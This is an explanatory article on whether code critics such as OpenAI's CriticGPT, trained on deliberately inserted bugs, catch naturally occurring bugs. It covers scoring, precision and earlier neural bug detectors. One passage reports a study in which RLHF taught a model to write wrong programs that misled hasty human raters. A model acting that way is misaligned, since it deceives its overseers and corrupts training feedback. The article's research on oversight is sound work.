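# Whether code critics trained on human-inserted bugs catch naturally occurring bugs

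## Inserted bugs, natural bugs and how a critic is scored

A code critic is a language model that reads a programming task and a program written for it, then describes the problems it finds. Developers often train critics on inserted bugs, which a person, a rule or another model has deliberately put into a working program. Users want critics to catch natural bugs, which a person or a model makes while trying to write correct code. It matters whether training on inserted bugs makes a critic better at catching natural ones, because hardly anyone has enough natural bugs to train on. The main case is CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024.

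### One function with two different bugs

The function below should return the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It contains an inserted bug, made up for illustration.

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a).intersection(set(b)))
    shared.sort(key=str)
    return shared
```

The argument `key=str` makes Python sort numbers as text, so 10 comes before 9. Lists of single digits still sort correctly, so a quick test would pass. Someone who inserts this bug on purpose knows what it breaks and could write the ideal review comment straight away.

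The second version is real code that ChatGPT wrote for a problem in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, with only the variable names changed. It is the opening example in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023).

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a).intersection(set(b)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

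Here the function sorts the list and then converts it to a set again to remove duplicates that are already gone. A Python set keeps no order, so this can undo the sorting. On the *EvalPlus Poster*, `common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1])` returns `[8, 1, 6]`. HumanEval's own tests missed the error. Liu and colleagues exposed it by raising the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. With the larger test suite, the measured success rates of the models they tried fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent, because many programs previously counted as correct contained natural bugs.

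Both bugs spoil the order of a list and fit on one line, but the redundant `set` would be an odd choice for someone inserting a bug on purpose. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's early code model Codex caused an error by adding a feature that nobody had requested, and treats this as something a human developer would rarely do.

### Why developers want critics

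Much of the demand comes from the way companies train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can follow instructions and collect human preferences between its answers (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting what the raters would prefer. Then they adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks whose answers a computer can check.

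If a rater overlooks a bug, nothing in this procedure corrects the mistake. The reward model learns to score the buggy program highly, and the next language model learns to write more programs like it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The students accepted 29.6% of wrong programs from a model before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards, although the model had barely improved at the task. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the students' few tests. However, the training score for code came from a stand-in for hasty raters, which rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. The stand-in agreed with the students' judgements nearly as well as the students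 agreed with each other.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the OpenAI paper that introduced CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran the critic on ChatGPT answers from the company's data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be due to selection, since the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged. Most of the tasks were also not code. Still, the first raters had clearly missed errors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that mistakes become harder to spot as models improve, because the remaining ones are subtler.

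Programmers who use AI-written code have the same trouble outside training. In the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a quarter of the 116 respondents said they read every line before running the code, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

### Why developers insert bugs

A person who inserts a bug knows where it is and can describe it to a rater, who can then more easily check whether a critique mentions it. This helps most with critics that write free text, because a rater may be unable to judge an obscure complaint or notice a serious problem that the critique leaves out.

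The other great advantage of inserted bugs is that they can be made in large numbers. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones in practice. They searched the histories of open-source projects for cases where a programmer had used the wrong variable, which gave them 626 real examples to train on, and they made 147,409 more by inserting such bugs at random. Natural bugs in model-written code are also hard to collect at scale because records of which code came from a model are patchy, so *Tricky²* (2026), a benchmark that mixes human and model errors, uses inserted model bugs.

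The easiest buggy programs to produce are mutants, which are made by altering a program with a simple automatic rule, such as swapping one operator for another. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when training teaches a model to bluff, makes mutants from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with reference solutions. It changes one place in a solution, for example by shifting an index by one or dropping a condition, and keeps the mutant only if it fails at least one hidden test that the original passes. This yields 7,358 buggy programs from 726 of the problems.

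Developers can also control how hard an inserted bug is to catch, which they can't do with natural bugs. The person inserting the bug can try again if the current critic spots it too easily, as OpenAI's contractors did.

### What a critic may learn instead

A critic trained on inserted bugs may learn the habits of whoever inserted them, and these habits are sometimes crude. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that DebugBench, a collection containing bugs that GPT-4 inserted, has variables whose names or values reveal the bug, including one called `unclosedString`. A critic could flag that line without understanding the program.

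Careful inserters leave fainter traces, and research on language understanding gives some idea of how much these can matter. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of questions and sentence pairs written by paid workers. They trained a model on some writers' work and tested it on the work of others. On one collection, OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same data. To check whether the unfamiliar writers had produced harder questions, they moved a small share of a writer's examples into the training set. On two of the collections, accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples then rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the drop came more from writers' habits than from difficulty. The third collection, which was by far the largest and had the most writers, showed little of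 this effect. A large and varied group of bug inserters might therefore avoid some of the problem.

That study did not involve writing code, but there are reasons to expect something similar with bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, suggests that a mutant differs from correct code in a single visible token, whereas a model's own bug is surrounded by code generated to look right. *BugPilot* (2025) raises the same concern about bugs that models insert deliberately. CriticGPT provides a more direct sign, since McAleese and colleagues observed that one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs it had trained on.

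### Catch rate, precision and false reports

Scoring usually starts from a reference bug, a known bug with a written description. For ChatGPT's function, the description might be "the last line loses the sorted order". The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of known bugs that a critic points out. A critic that judges the function faulty because of a nonexistent crash has not caught this bug, even though its verdict on the program is correct.

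McAleese and colleagues therefore rated critiques by critique-bug inclusion (CBI). A rater reads the reference description of a bug and marks, from 1 to 7, whether the critique mentions that particular bug. *Honesty Is a Race* avoids human raters by making the critic supply a counterexample, an input on which the program gives a different result from a correct solution. The lists `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]` would be a counterexample for the function above.

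Comprehensiveness is a broader rating of whether a critique covers every clear and severe problem. It includes bugs that nobody has described in advance, which is useful with natural code, but the rater has to know what the critique missed. In the CriticGPT study, raters agreed noticeably less about comprehensiveness than about CBI.

A critic can also report too much. Suppose it warns that `common` crashes when one list is empty. The function returns an empty list in that case, so the warning is a hallucinated bug, a reported problem that does not exist. A complaint that the name `common` is vague would be a nitpick: true, but too minor to be useful. Precision is the share of a critic's reports that are real bugs, and both kinds of comment lower it. When the critic gives one verdict per program, the formulas are

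precision = buggy programs flagged ÷ all programs flagged

catch rate = buggy programs flagged ÷ all buggy programs

For critiques with several comments, testers can count comments instead of programs, and the resulting precision is a different number.

Critics that catch more bugs tend to be less precise. Longer critiques in the CriticGPT study caught more bugs but also contained more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, so a rise in catch rate may only mean that a critic is writing more. The best balance depends on the use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tolerate over-sensitive checks when the output trains another model. For a reviewer that programmers read, they weigh the expected benefit of a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm, and they accept a somewhat lower catch rate to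 get fewer false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common bugs are in the code under review. In a hypothetical example, a critic reviews 1,000 programs, catches 50% of the buggy ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| Buggy programs in 1,000 | Buggy programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 25 | about 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | about 53% |
| 10 | 5 | 49.5 | about 9% |

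The critic is the same in every row. With 500 buggy programs, 250 of its 275 flags are right. With 10, it raises about 55 flags and only 5 are right, because 5% of 990 sound programs is far more than half of 10 buggy ones. If *p* is the share of programs that are buggy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound programs wrongly flagged, then

precision = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The hypothetical critic's precision would be about 0.5% if there were one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. He et al. saw a similar effect in a real detector of misused variables, whose precision fell to 3% when they added a large amount of correct code to a test set of real bugs.

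A test set of only buggy programs cannot expose this weakness, because it contains no correct programs to flag. *Honesty Is a Race* pairs each mutant in its test set with a correct copy. Before any training on the task, the model called 62% of the buggy programs buggy and 71% of the correct ones correct. If the other 29% count as wrongly flagged, its precision is about 68% on this even mixture, but would be about 2% if one program in a hundred were buggy.

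### Three claims about natural bugs

To check whether a critic trained on inserted bugs does well on natural bugs, testers need natural bugs and some count of false reports. This test doesn't show whether the skill came from the inserted bugs, because the language model learned from a great deal of code before it was trained as a critic and may already have been good at finding bugs.

The claim that the critic does as well on natural bugs as on inserted ones is a different claim, and the difficulty of the two test sets matters a great deal when testing it. If a human reviewer had already noticed the natural bugs, they may be the easy ones, and the critic could score equally on both sets even though it handles natural bugs worse than inserted bugs of the same difficulty.

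Transfer is improvement on natural bugs caused by training on inserted ones, which is different from both claims. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that training raises a model's catch rate on inserted bugs from 50% to 80% while its catch rate on natural bugs stays at 60%. The model does reasonably well on natural bugs, but there has been no transfer. Another model might go from 30% to 80% on inserted bugs and from 20% to 35% on natural ones. It is still poor at catching natural bugs, and much worse at them than at inserted ones, but its 15-point gain on natural bugs is transfer if its false reports have not increased and nothing else in its training changed.

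A test of transfer compares two versions of the same model, one trained on inserted bugs and one not, on the same natural bugs. The two versions should have similar amounts of training and similar rates of false reports. Any gain might still come from practice in writing critiques of any kind. To rule that out, developers have to train the comparison version on critiques of unaltered programs.

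## Neural bug detectors of 2018 to 2022, trained on altered code and tested on GitHub bugs

Several years before CriticGPT, researchers were training neural networks on inserted bugs and testing them on natural ones. These bug detectors were far smaller than today's language models and wrote no critiques. A typical one took a function as input, predicted whether it had a bug, and marked the suspected mistake with a proposed replacement. Testing transfer requires training the same network several times on different mixtures of inserted and natural bugs, which researchers could do because these networks were small.

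### Bugs made by rule and bugs found in project histories

In *DeepBugs*, Pradel and Sen (2018) trained a separate classifier for each kind of mistake, such as a wrong operator or two swapped arguments. For swapped arguments, they collected function calls from existing code, assumed they were correct, and swapped the arguments to create buggy versions. The classifier had a single hidden layer of 200 units and returned the probability that a call was buggy.

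Later detectors read whole functions and looked for a faulty token, meaning a single name, operator or number. Many of them dealt with wrong-variable bugs. A natural example comes from the image library imgaug, where a detector found it in 2022. A function that shifts an image compares the horizontal distance `x_px` with a small threshold twice, and should then do the same with the vertical distance `y_px`. Instead, the second pair of comparisons reads:

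```python
y_px < 1e-4 or x_px > 1e-4
```

The last comparison should use `y_px`. A rule that replaces one variable with another from the same function could have produced exactly this mistake.

To test detectors on natural bugs, researchers searched the histories of open-source projects for fixes. If a programmer had corrected a function by changing one variable to another, the earlier version counted as buggy. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) searched the accessible repositories of all 285,000 packages in the Python Package Index this way. The resulting dataset, PyPIBugs, contains the 2,374 bugs that remained after filtering by hand.

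The method misses many natural bugs, because it finds only those that someone noticed and fixed, and only if the fix matches one of the rules used for inserting bugs. Allamanis and colleagues also suspect that programmers catch most mistakes of this kind while testing on their own machines, before the code enters the project's history. Because the fixes must match the insertion rules, the natural bugs in these tests have the same form as the inserted ones, but differ in which variables and operators are confused, and where in the code.

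### Attempts to insert better bugs

Detectors trained on random alterations did well on other random alterations but badly on natural bugs. One response was to choose the alterations more carefully. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) compared two rules for making wrong-operator bugs. The weak rule substituted any operator at random. The strong rule came from mutation testing, which checks whether a test suite detects small alterations to code. Under this rule, for instance, a comparison could be replaced only with another comparison.

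A simple detector trained with the weak rule correctly classified 89.02% of examples when the test bugs came from the same rule, but only 53.88% of natural operator bugs and their fixes, which is barely better than chance. The detector trained with the strong rule scored lower on bugs from its own rule, at 73.39%, but higher on the natural bugs, at 59.70%.

Richter and Wehrheim then trained a second network to guess a hidden token from the code around it, and used its guesses as the inserted bugs. These bugs fit their surroundings, and a detector trained on them located 32.53% of 118 natural wrong-variable bugs in Java, compared with 18.46% for the same type of network trained on ordinary mutants. Further training on two million ordinary mutants raised the detector's accuracy at locating inserted bugs from 48.51% to 85.12%, but its accuracy on the natural wrong-variable bugs fell from 32.53%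 to 24.48%, a drop of only about ten bugs. The same extra training helped a little on natural operator bugs.

Allamanis and colleagues instead tried to make the inserted bugs harder. Their system, BugLab, trains two networks against each other. A selector picks where and how to alter a function, and a detector tries to locate and undo the change. The selector learns to pick the alterations that the detector handles worst, so the training bugs get harder as the detector improves.

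With the learned selector, the detector found and correctly repaired 24.2% of the bugs in PyPIBugs, up from 21.2% with randomly chosen alterations. The two versions scored almost the same on a test set of random alterations, at 69.6% and 69.4%, so the selector helped mainly on natural bugs. It also made the detector flag code more often. The detector recognised 32.9% of the corrected versions of the same functions as free of bugs, down from 47.5%. A measure that combines precision and catch rate across all flagging thresholds still rose from 0.108 to 0.160, so more frequent flagging doesn't explain the whole gain.

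The selector's bugs were harder to detect than random ones, but they were not much like the mistakes programmers make. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs but only 11.9% of the natural bugs in PyPIBugs, while wrong comparison operators were less than half as common as in PyPIBugs. Some of the selector's changes were not bugs. Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` has no effect. BugLab still counted such changes as bugs, and the detector learned to report them.

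Allamanis and colleagues ran their best detector on popular Python packages, inspected 1,000 of its warnings, and found 19 real bugs, a precision of about 2%. Most of the false warnings were about numbers and true-or-false values. Many of these were default settings, such as how often to retry a network request, where another value would have been just as correct.

### Two separate shifts

He and colleagues wanted to know why detectors that were more than 90% accurate on inserted bugs did so badly on real projects. They took CuBERT, a 340-million-parameter network pretrained on a large body of source code, and trained it to detect wrong-variable bugs using equal numbers of correct and altered functions. They then tested it on three sets of Python functions.

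The first set contained 336 correct functions and 336 with inserted bugs, and the detector was almost perfect on it. The second set had 336 natural bugs from project histories in place of the inserted ones. Precision fell by 7 percentage points, and the share of bugs caught fell by 56. The third set kept the natural bugs and added correct code from the same projects, for a total of 61,539 correct functions. Precision fell to 3%.

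The detector was the same throughout, so both drops come from changes in the test. The first change replaced the bugs with a different kind, most of which the detector missed. The second added sound code, which made bugs rarer and so lowered precision, but it could not affect the catch rate because the 336 bugs stayed the same. Even the third set was easier than real code, with about 183 sound functions for each buggy one instead of the estimated 2,000.

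An earlier study, *Neural Bug Finding* (Habib and Pradel, 2019), shows that precision can fall sharply when bugs are rare, even if the kind of bug stays the same. Habib and Pradel ran Google's code checker Error Prone on 112 Java projects and trained networks to predict 20 kinds of warning, without inserting any bugs. On test sets with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged methods, the median precision was 91.12%. At the natural frequency of the warnings, it was 0.46%, although the median catch rate barely changed, from 94.12% to 92.78%.

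One of the 20 warnings concerns Java classes that define their own `equals` method without a matching `hashCode`. The network had learned to flag every method beginning `public boolean equals(Object`. Few of the randomly chosen correct methods in the balanced test began that way, so precision was 98% on that test, but it fell to 8% when all the correct methods were included.

Low precision on real projects is therefore weak evidence that the training bugs were unrealistic. BugLab's 2% precision reflects both shifts, and the paper's inspection of warnings cannot show how much each contributed.

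### Inserted bugs first, natural bugs second

As a remedy, He and colleagues trained CuBERT in two phases. The first phase used about 150,000 functions with inserted bugs and the same number of sound ones. The second used a few hundred natural bugs among a much larger number of sound functions. For wrong variables, the second phase used the 626 natural bugs among 118,888 sound functions, and the test set came from other projects.

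They compared this sequence with four alternatives. All the figures below are percentages on natural bugs at the test set's low frequency.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: catch rate | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.43 | 35.42 | 9.69 | 49.08 |
| Natural bugs only | 0 | 0 | 47.74 | 25.87 |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 5.66 | 24.11 | 12.97 | 41.55 |
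| Inserted bugs in both phases | 35.59 | 6.25 | 26.85 | 5.91 |
| Inserted, then natural | 64.79 | 13.69 | 52.30 | 43.99 |

Detectors at the time were usually trained only on inserted bugs. Based on the percentages in the table, this detector caught 119 of the 336 wrong-variable bugs and flagged roughly 3,350 correct functions as buggy.

The detector trained only on natural bugs skipped the first phase. For wrong-variable bugs, it learned to classify every function as correct, so it caught none. Adding the first phase raised the number caught to 46. For wrong-operator bugs, adding the first phase raised the number caught from 127 to 216 out of 491 and slightly improved precision. This is good evidence of transfer, although the two-phase network also had more training overall.

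The mixed row tests whether the order of training matters. The detector was trained on the same examples as in the full sequence, but mixed together. The inserted wrong-variable bugs outnumbered the natural ones by more than 200 to one, and the natural ones had little influence.

For the fourth row, He and colleagues kept the large number of sound functions in the second phase but replaced the natural bugs with inserted ones. Comparing this row with training on inserted bugs only shows mainly the effect of a realistic bug frequency. The detector flagged far fewer functions, and on wrong variables its precision rose tenfold while its catch rate fell from 35.42% to 6.25%. Comparing the fourth row with the last shows the effect of using natural bugs at the same frequency. With natural bugs, the detector caught 46 wrong variables instead of 21 and flagged 25 sound functions instead of 38.

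A detector can look better just because it reports less. To check for this, He and colleagues varied the probability threshold for raising a warning and calculated average precision, which summarises the results across all thresholds. For wrong variables and wrong operators, the full training sequence scored three to four times as high as training on inserted bugs only or on the mixture, so the detector had become better at telling buggy functions from sound ones.

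Swapped arguments did not fit the pattern. The full sequence had the highest precision, 73.68%, but caught only 14 of 246 bugs, compared with 19 when both phases used inserted bugs. Its average precision was not clearly better than that of training on inserted bugs only. He and colleagues attributed this to the nature of these bugs and left the question open.

They also trained a smaller network, using BugLab's learned selector to choose the inserted bugs for the first phase. The choice of inserted bugs can still matter when a second phase of training on natural bugs follows. On wrong operators, the network caught 32.18% of bugs when the first phase used BugLab's bugs and 11.81% when it used random alterations, and precision was also higher with BugLab's bugs. On wrong variables, the network caught almost nothing after the second phase with either kind of inserted bug.

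Finally, He and colleagues ran the full detectors on more than a thousand open-source projects. Two of the researchers independently judged 100 randomly chosen warnings of each kind and then settled their disagreements.

| Warnings inspected | Bugs | Code quality issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, style warnings removed | 37 | 11 | 52 |
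| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

For wrong variables, this is much better than BugLab's 19 in 1,000, and the maintainers of NumPy and other projects accepted corrections. Most of the wrong-operator warnings were about style, such as writing `!= None` where Python's conventions call for `is not None`. The detector had learned to report these because its natural training bugs included similar changes from project histories, which the collection method had counted as bug fixes. Its precision of 52.30% on the test set therefore partly measures how well it recognises poor style. Inspecting warnings also cannot show how many bugs the detector missed in these projects, but on the wrong-variable test set it missed 290 of 336.

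### The same sequence with more natural bugs

In *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, Richter and Wehrheim (2022) used a similar training sequence, which they called RealiT. They trained a six-layer network first on mutants, up to 100 for each function, and then on about 33,000 natural bug fixes from Python projects. They tested it on 2,028 bugs from PyPIBugs and a separate collection of functions presumed to be correct.

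| Training | Natural bugs located and repaired (%) | Sound functions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants only | 25.10 | 33.41 |
| Natural fixes only | 12.67 | 19.32 |
| Mutants, then mutants placed in corrected functions | 27.66 | 27.72 |
| Mutants, then natural fixes | 39.00 | 29.53 |

Training on mutants alone beat training on natural fixes alone, and training on mutants first and then on natural fixes beat both. However, the network trained only on natural fixes also flagged fewer sound functions, so it may have done worse partly because it flagged functions less readily. For the third row, Richter and Wehrheim inserted mutants into the corrected versions of functions that had once contained a natural bug. This second phase of training used realistic locations but none of the programmers' actual mistakes, and it improved the network by less than three points. Most of the 14-point gain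 from natural fixes therefore seems to come from the mistakes themselves.

The results also varied by type of bug. The detector trained only on mutants located and repaired 28.73% of wrong-variable bugs, compared with 7.43% for the one trained only on natural fixes. On one group of wrong-operator bugs, the detector trained only on natural fixes did better, at 30.99% compared with 14.08%. The detector from He and colleagues, when trained only on natural bugs, also learned something about operators but nothing about variables. One possible reason is that the same few operators recur in every project, so a detector can learn from a small number of real mistakes, whereas variable names change from one function to the next.

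After training on natural fixes, the network's score on mutants fell from 77.41% to 67.09%. Richter and Wehrheim think it forgot patterns that had helped only with mutants. Testing on inserted bugs alone would have made the second phase of training look harmful.

The two studies seem to disagree about wrong variables. He and colleagues' second phase lowered the catch rate for these bugs, while RealiT's increased the number found. Richter and Wehrheim had many more natural fixes, and they mainly credit showing the network equal numbers of buggy and sound functions in both phases. The drawback is that RealiT flags 29.53% of sound functions. With 183 sound functions for every buggy one, as in He and colleagues' test, fewer than 2% of its flags would be for buggy functions even if it caught every bug.

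### Differences from language-model critics

These detectors started with little or no ability to find bugs. CuBERT learned nothing from several hundred natural wrong-variable bugs until it had been trained on inserted ones. GPT-4 could already criticise code before OpenAI trained it as a critic, so inserted bugs may add less to its ability. But a larger model might also learn more general lessons from the same inserted bugs. Experiments with small networks cannot show which effect is stronger.

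The bugs were also very simple, and almost all of them could be fixed by changing one token. The detectors were given only the function, with no description of what it was supposed to do, so they had to find a name or operator that looked out of place. A critic reviewing ChatGPT's answers also has to find forgotten cases and misunderstood instructions, where every token may look natural. The catch rate of He and colleagues' detector fell by 56 points from inserted to natural bugs, even though both had the same form. The fall could be larger when the forms differ as well, though a model that understands the task may cope better.

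Finally, people wrote the natural bugs, which then stayed in a project until someone corrected them. Language models make different mistakes, such as ChatGPT's redundant `set` in the function `common`. They also make mistakes more often, so the rarity of bugs, which ruined the early detectors' precision, is a much smaller problem for a critic of ChatGPT's answers, though the difference between inserted and natural bugs remains.

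## How OpenAI trained CriticGPT on tampered programs

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, which McAleese and colleagues call tampering. Most of the earlier detectors learned from bugs made by rules that changed a single token, whereas a contractor could edit any part of a program and then explain in writing what was wrong with it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had already trained language models to imitate human critiques of model-written summaries. To test whether the models' critiques helped people, they asked writers for misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and had the same writers note down the "intended" critique. Knowing the flaw let the researchers tell whether readers were finding more real problems or just accepting more bad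 critiques. Readers who saw the model's critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. CriticGPT was also trained on deliberate flaws, which Saunders and colleagues had used only for testing.

### Inserting a bug and checking it

The programs came from data OpenAI was collecting to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each.

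In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a function that makes a list of *n* lists, and the answer contains this code:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The original makes *n* separate empty lists, while the tampered version makes one and refers to it *n* times. For *n* = 3, both display as `[[], [], []]`, so the bug doesn't show until a program changes one of the lists. Adding 1 to the first list gives `[[1], [], []]` in the original but `[[1], [1], [1]]` in the tampered version.

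The contractor then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. Here they explain that the line creates several references to the same list, so an edit to one changes all of them. The description serves as both the reference bug and a human-written critique.

To keep the bugs from being too easy, OpenAI also asked contractors to confirm that a language-model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found the bug too easily, the contractor tried a trickier one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. They updated the critic twice while collecting data, so contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT.

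The check is fairly lenient and mainly removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time. If a critic has probability *q* of catching a bug on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in about 88% of checks, and one it catches 90% of the time still passes in about 27%.

Training on examples that fool a model can reduce accuracy on ordinary examples. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly split paid workers into groups that wrote questions about short passages. Some wrote ordinary questions, while others earned a bonus for each question that a language model answered wrongly. The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of each kind of question. When trained on questions that had fooled another model, BERT, the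 model RoBERTa answered 49.2% of new questions of that kind exactly right, compared with about 43% when trained on ordinary questions. But it answered only 67.9% of ordinary questions exactly right, compared with 74.4% when trained on ordinary questions. Models trained on questions written to fool a model also usually did worse on 12 other varied sets of questions.

A critic trained on bugs that ChatGPT missed could likewise get better at catching tricky inserted bugs but worse at catching ordinary bugs. The risk may be smaller for CriticGPT, because it started from a far more capable model and OpenAI's check accepted many bugs that ChatGPT usually caught. The analogy is still a reason to test on bugs that nobody chose for being hard for a critic to catch.

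The paper's illustration also shows a weakness of reference bugs. The original answer has a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. This drops the last item and leaves the rest in order. The error is probably a mistake in the illustration, but ChatGPT's real answers can also contain bugs that the contractor did not insert. A critique that reports such a bug gets no credit for it in the CBI rating. The contractor can reward the critique in the overall ranking, but only if they recognise that the bug is real.

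### Four reasons for tampering

OpenAI could have collected ratings of critiques on unmodified answers instead, and McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not relying on this:

- Style affects which critique people prefer, so their preferences may make a critic look better than it is.
- Contractors may be unable to check a critique that makes an obscure claim.
- Contractors may not notice an important problem that a critique leaves out.
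- Many answers have no severe bug, which makes them less useful for improving critiques.

A reference bug helps most with the second and third problems, and contractors' ratings support this. Without a reference bug, two contractors comparing the same critiques of low-rated ChatGPT answers often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often on tampered programs that came with a description of the bug.

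McAleese and colleagues also preferred tampering to an existing collection of bugs because it produces buggy code similar to what a language model writes. This is true of the surrounding code, which ChatGPT writes, but a contractor writes the bug itself, and they acknowledge in discussing the paper's limitations that inserted bugs are quite different from a model's natural errors. In the RealiT experiments, placing mutants in realistic locations had helped much less than using programmers' actual mistakes.

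### From rankings to a trained critic

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the tampered program. Three came from language models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was made from the contractor's own description of the bug. OpenAI explains that having the same person insert the bug and compare the critiques made it easy to tell whether a critique had caught it.

The contractor rated each critique for CBI, comprehensiveness, nitpicks, hallucinated bugs and conciseness, and for its overall quality compared with the others. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, but they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful than their own.

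OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and used it to train CriticGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. CriticGPT received no separate reward for naming the inserted bug. Catching the bug mattered because contractors preferred critiques that did so, but accuracy, brevity and an absence of nitpicks also affected the ranking.

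McAleese and colleagues write that the "large majority" of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering and that they also included some unmodified code with no reference bug. The token counts in the paper's appendix suggest a more even mixture. Dividing the total length of the questions by their average length gives about 7,300 tampered programs, or 56% of the total, and 5,700 unmodified ones. The same calculation gives three model-written critiques for each tampered program, as expected, and four for each unmodified one.

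The reward model also learned from ordinary ChatGPT comparisons, in which people had ranked answers to varied requests. McAleese and colleagues chose the mixture that worked best on a validation set for critiques, which was all the critique comparisons plus as much ChatGPT data as they had the computing power to process. They trained CriticGPT itself only on requests for critiques. It started from the same pretrained model as the ChatGPT version in the study, but its later training used less computing power.

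CriticGPT learned from tampered programs, unmodified code and general human preferences, so comparing it with ChatGPT cannot show how much each contributed. McAleese and colleagues also trained a version without the tampered programs, and it did much worse.

The tampered programs were short, averaging 396 tokens (a few dozen lines of code), and 95% had no more than about 660. OpenAI notes that the work focused on errors a critic can point out in one place, although real mistakes can be spread across several parts of an answer. In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT shaped their methods for OpenAI's later code reviewer but was not suitable for practical deployment.

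### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to control the balance between bugs caught and false reports without retraining the critic. The procedure depends on the format of the critiques, which quote a piece of the program, called a highlight, and comment on it. Three backticks mark the start of each highlight.

The search works as follows:

1. The procedure adds three backticks to an empty critique. This forces the model to quote some code and comment on it. The model writes four alternative continuations.
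2. The reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure removes the marker that ends each critique, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight. It adds three more backticks, and the model writes four continuations of each critique.
4. The procedure repeats the scoring and continuation until it has completed four rounds.
5. From all the critiques in all the rounds, it chooses the one with the highest value of this formula:

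```text
rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights
```

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score, `num_highlights` is the number of highlights, and `LENGTH_MODIFIER` sets how much extra credit each highlight earns.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds produces eight, four from each of the two that the procedure kept. The total is

4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 critiques.

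Suppose a hypothetical critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while another has four highlights and a score of 0.7. If the length modifier adds 0.1 for each highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If it adds 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, and the longer one ranks higher. A long critique still needs a fairly high reward score, so padding it with worthless comments should not help, provided the reward model gives padded critiques low enough scores.

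McAleese and colleagues tried four search settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Unless noted, "CriticGPT" in the paper means the trained critic with search at the setting that averages four. They call the version without search "CriticGPT (RL only)", where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

The search uses the same reward model as the training, so contractors' rankings of critiques of tampered programs influence both how CriticGPT learns to write critiques and which critique the search selects. If the reward model has learned to favour comments about the kinds of bug that contractors insert, the search will favour them too.

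### Results on inserted bugs

OpenAI held back some tampered programs as a test set called Human Inserted Bugs, and used a separate set of ChatGPT's errors to test how well CriticGPT caught naturally occurring bugs. For a human comparison, contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers also reviewed the programs. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

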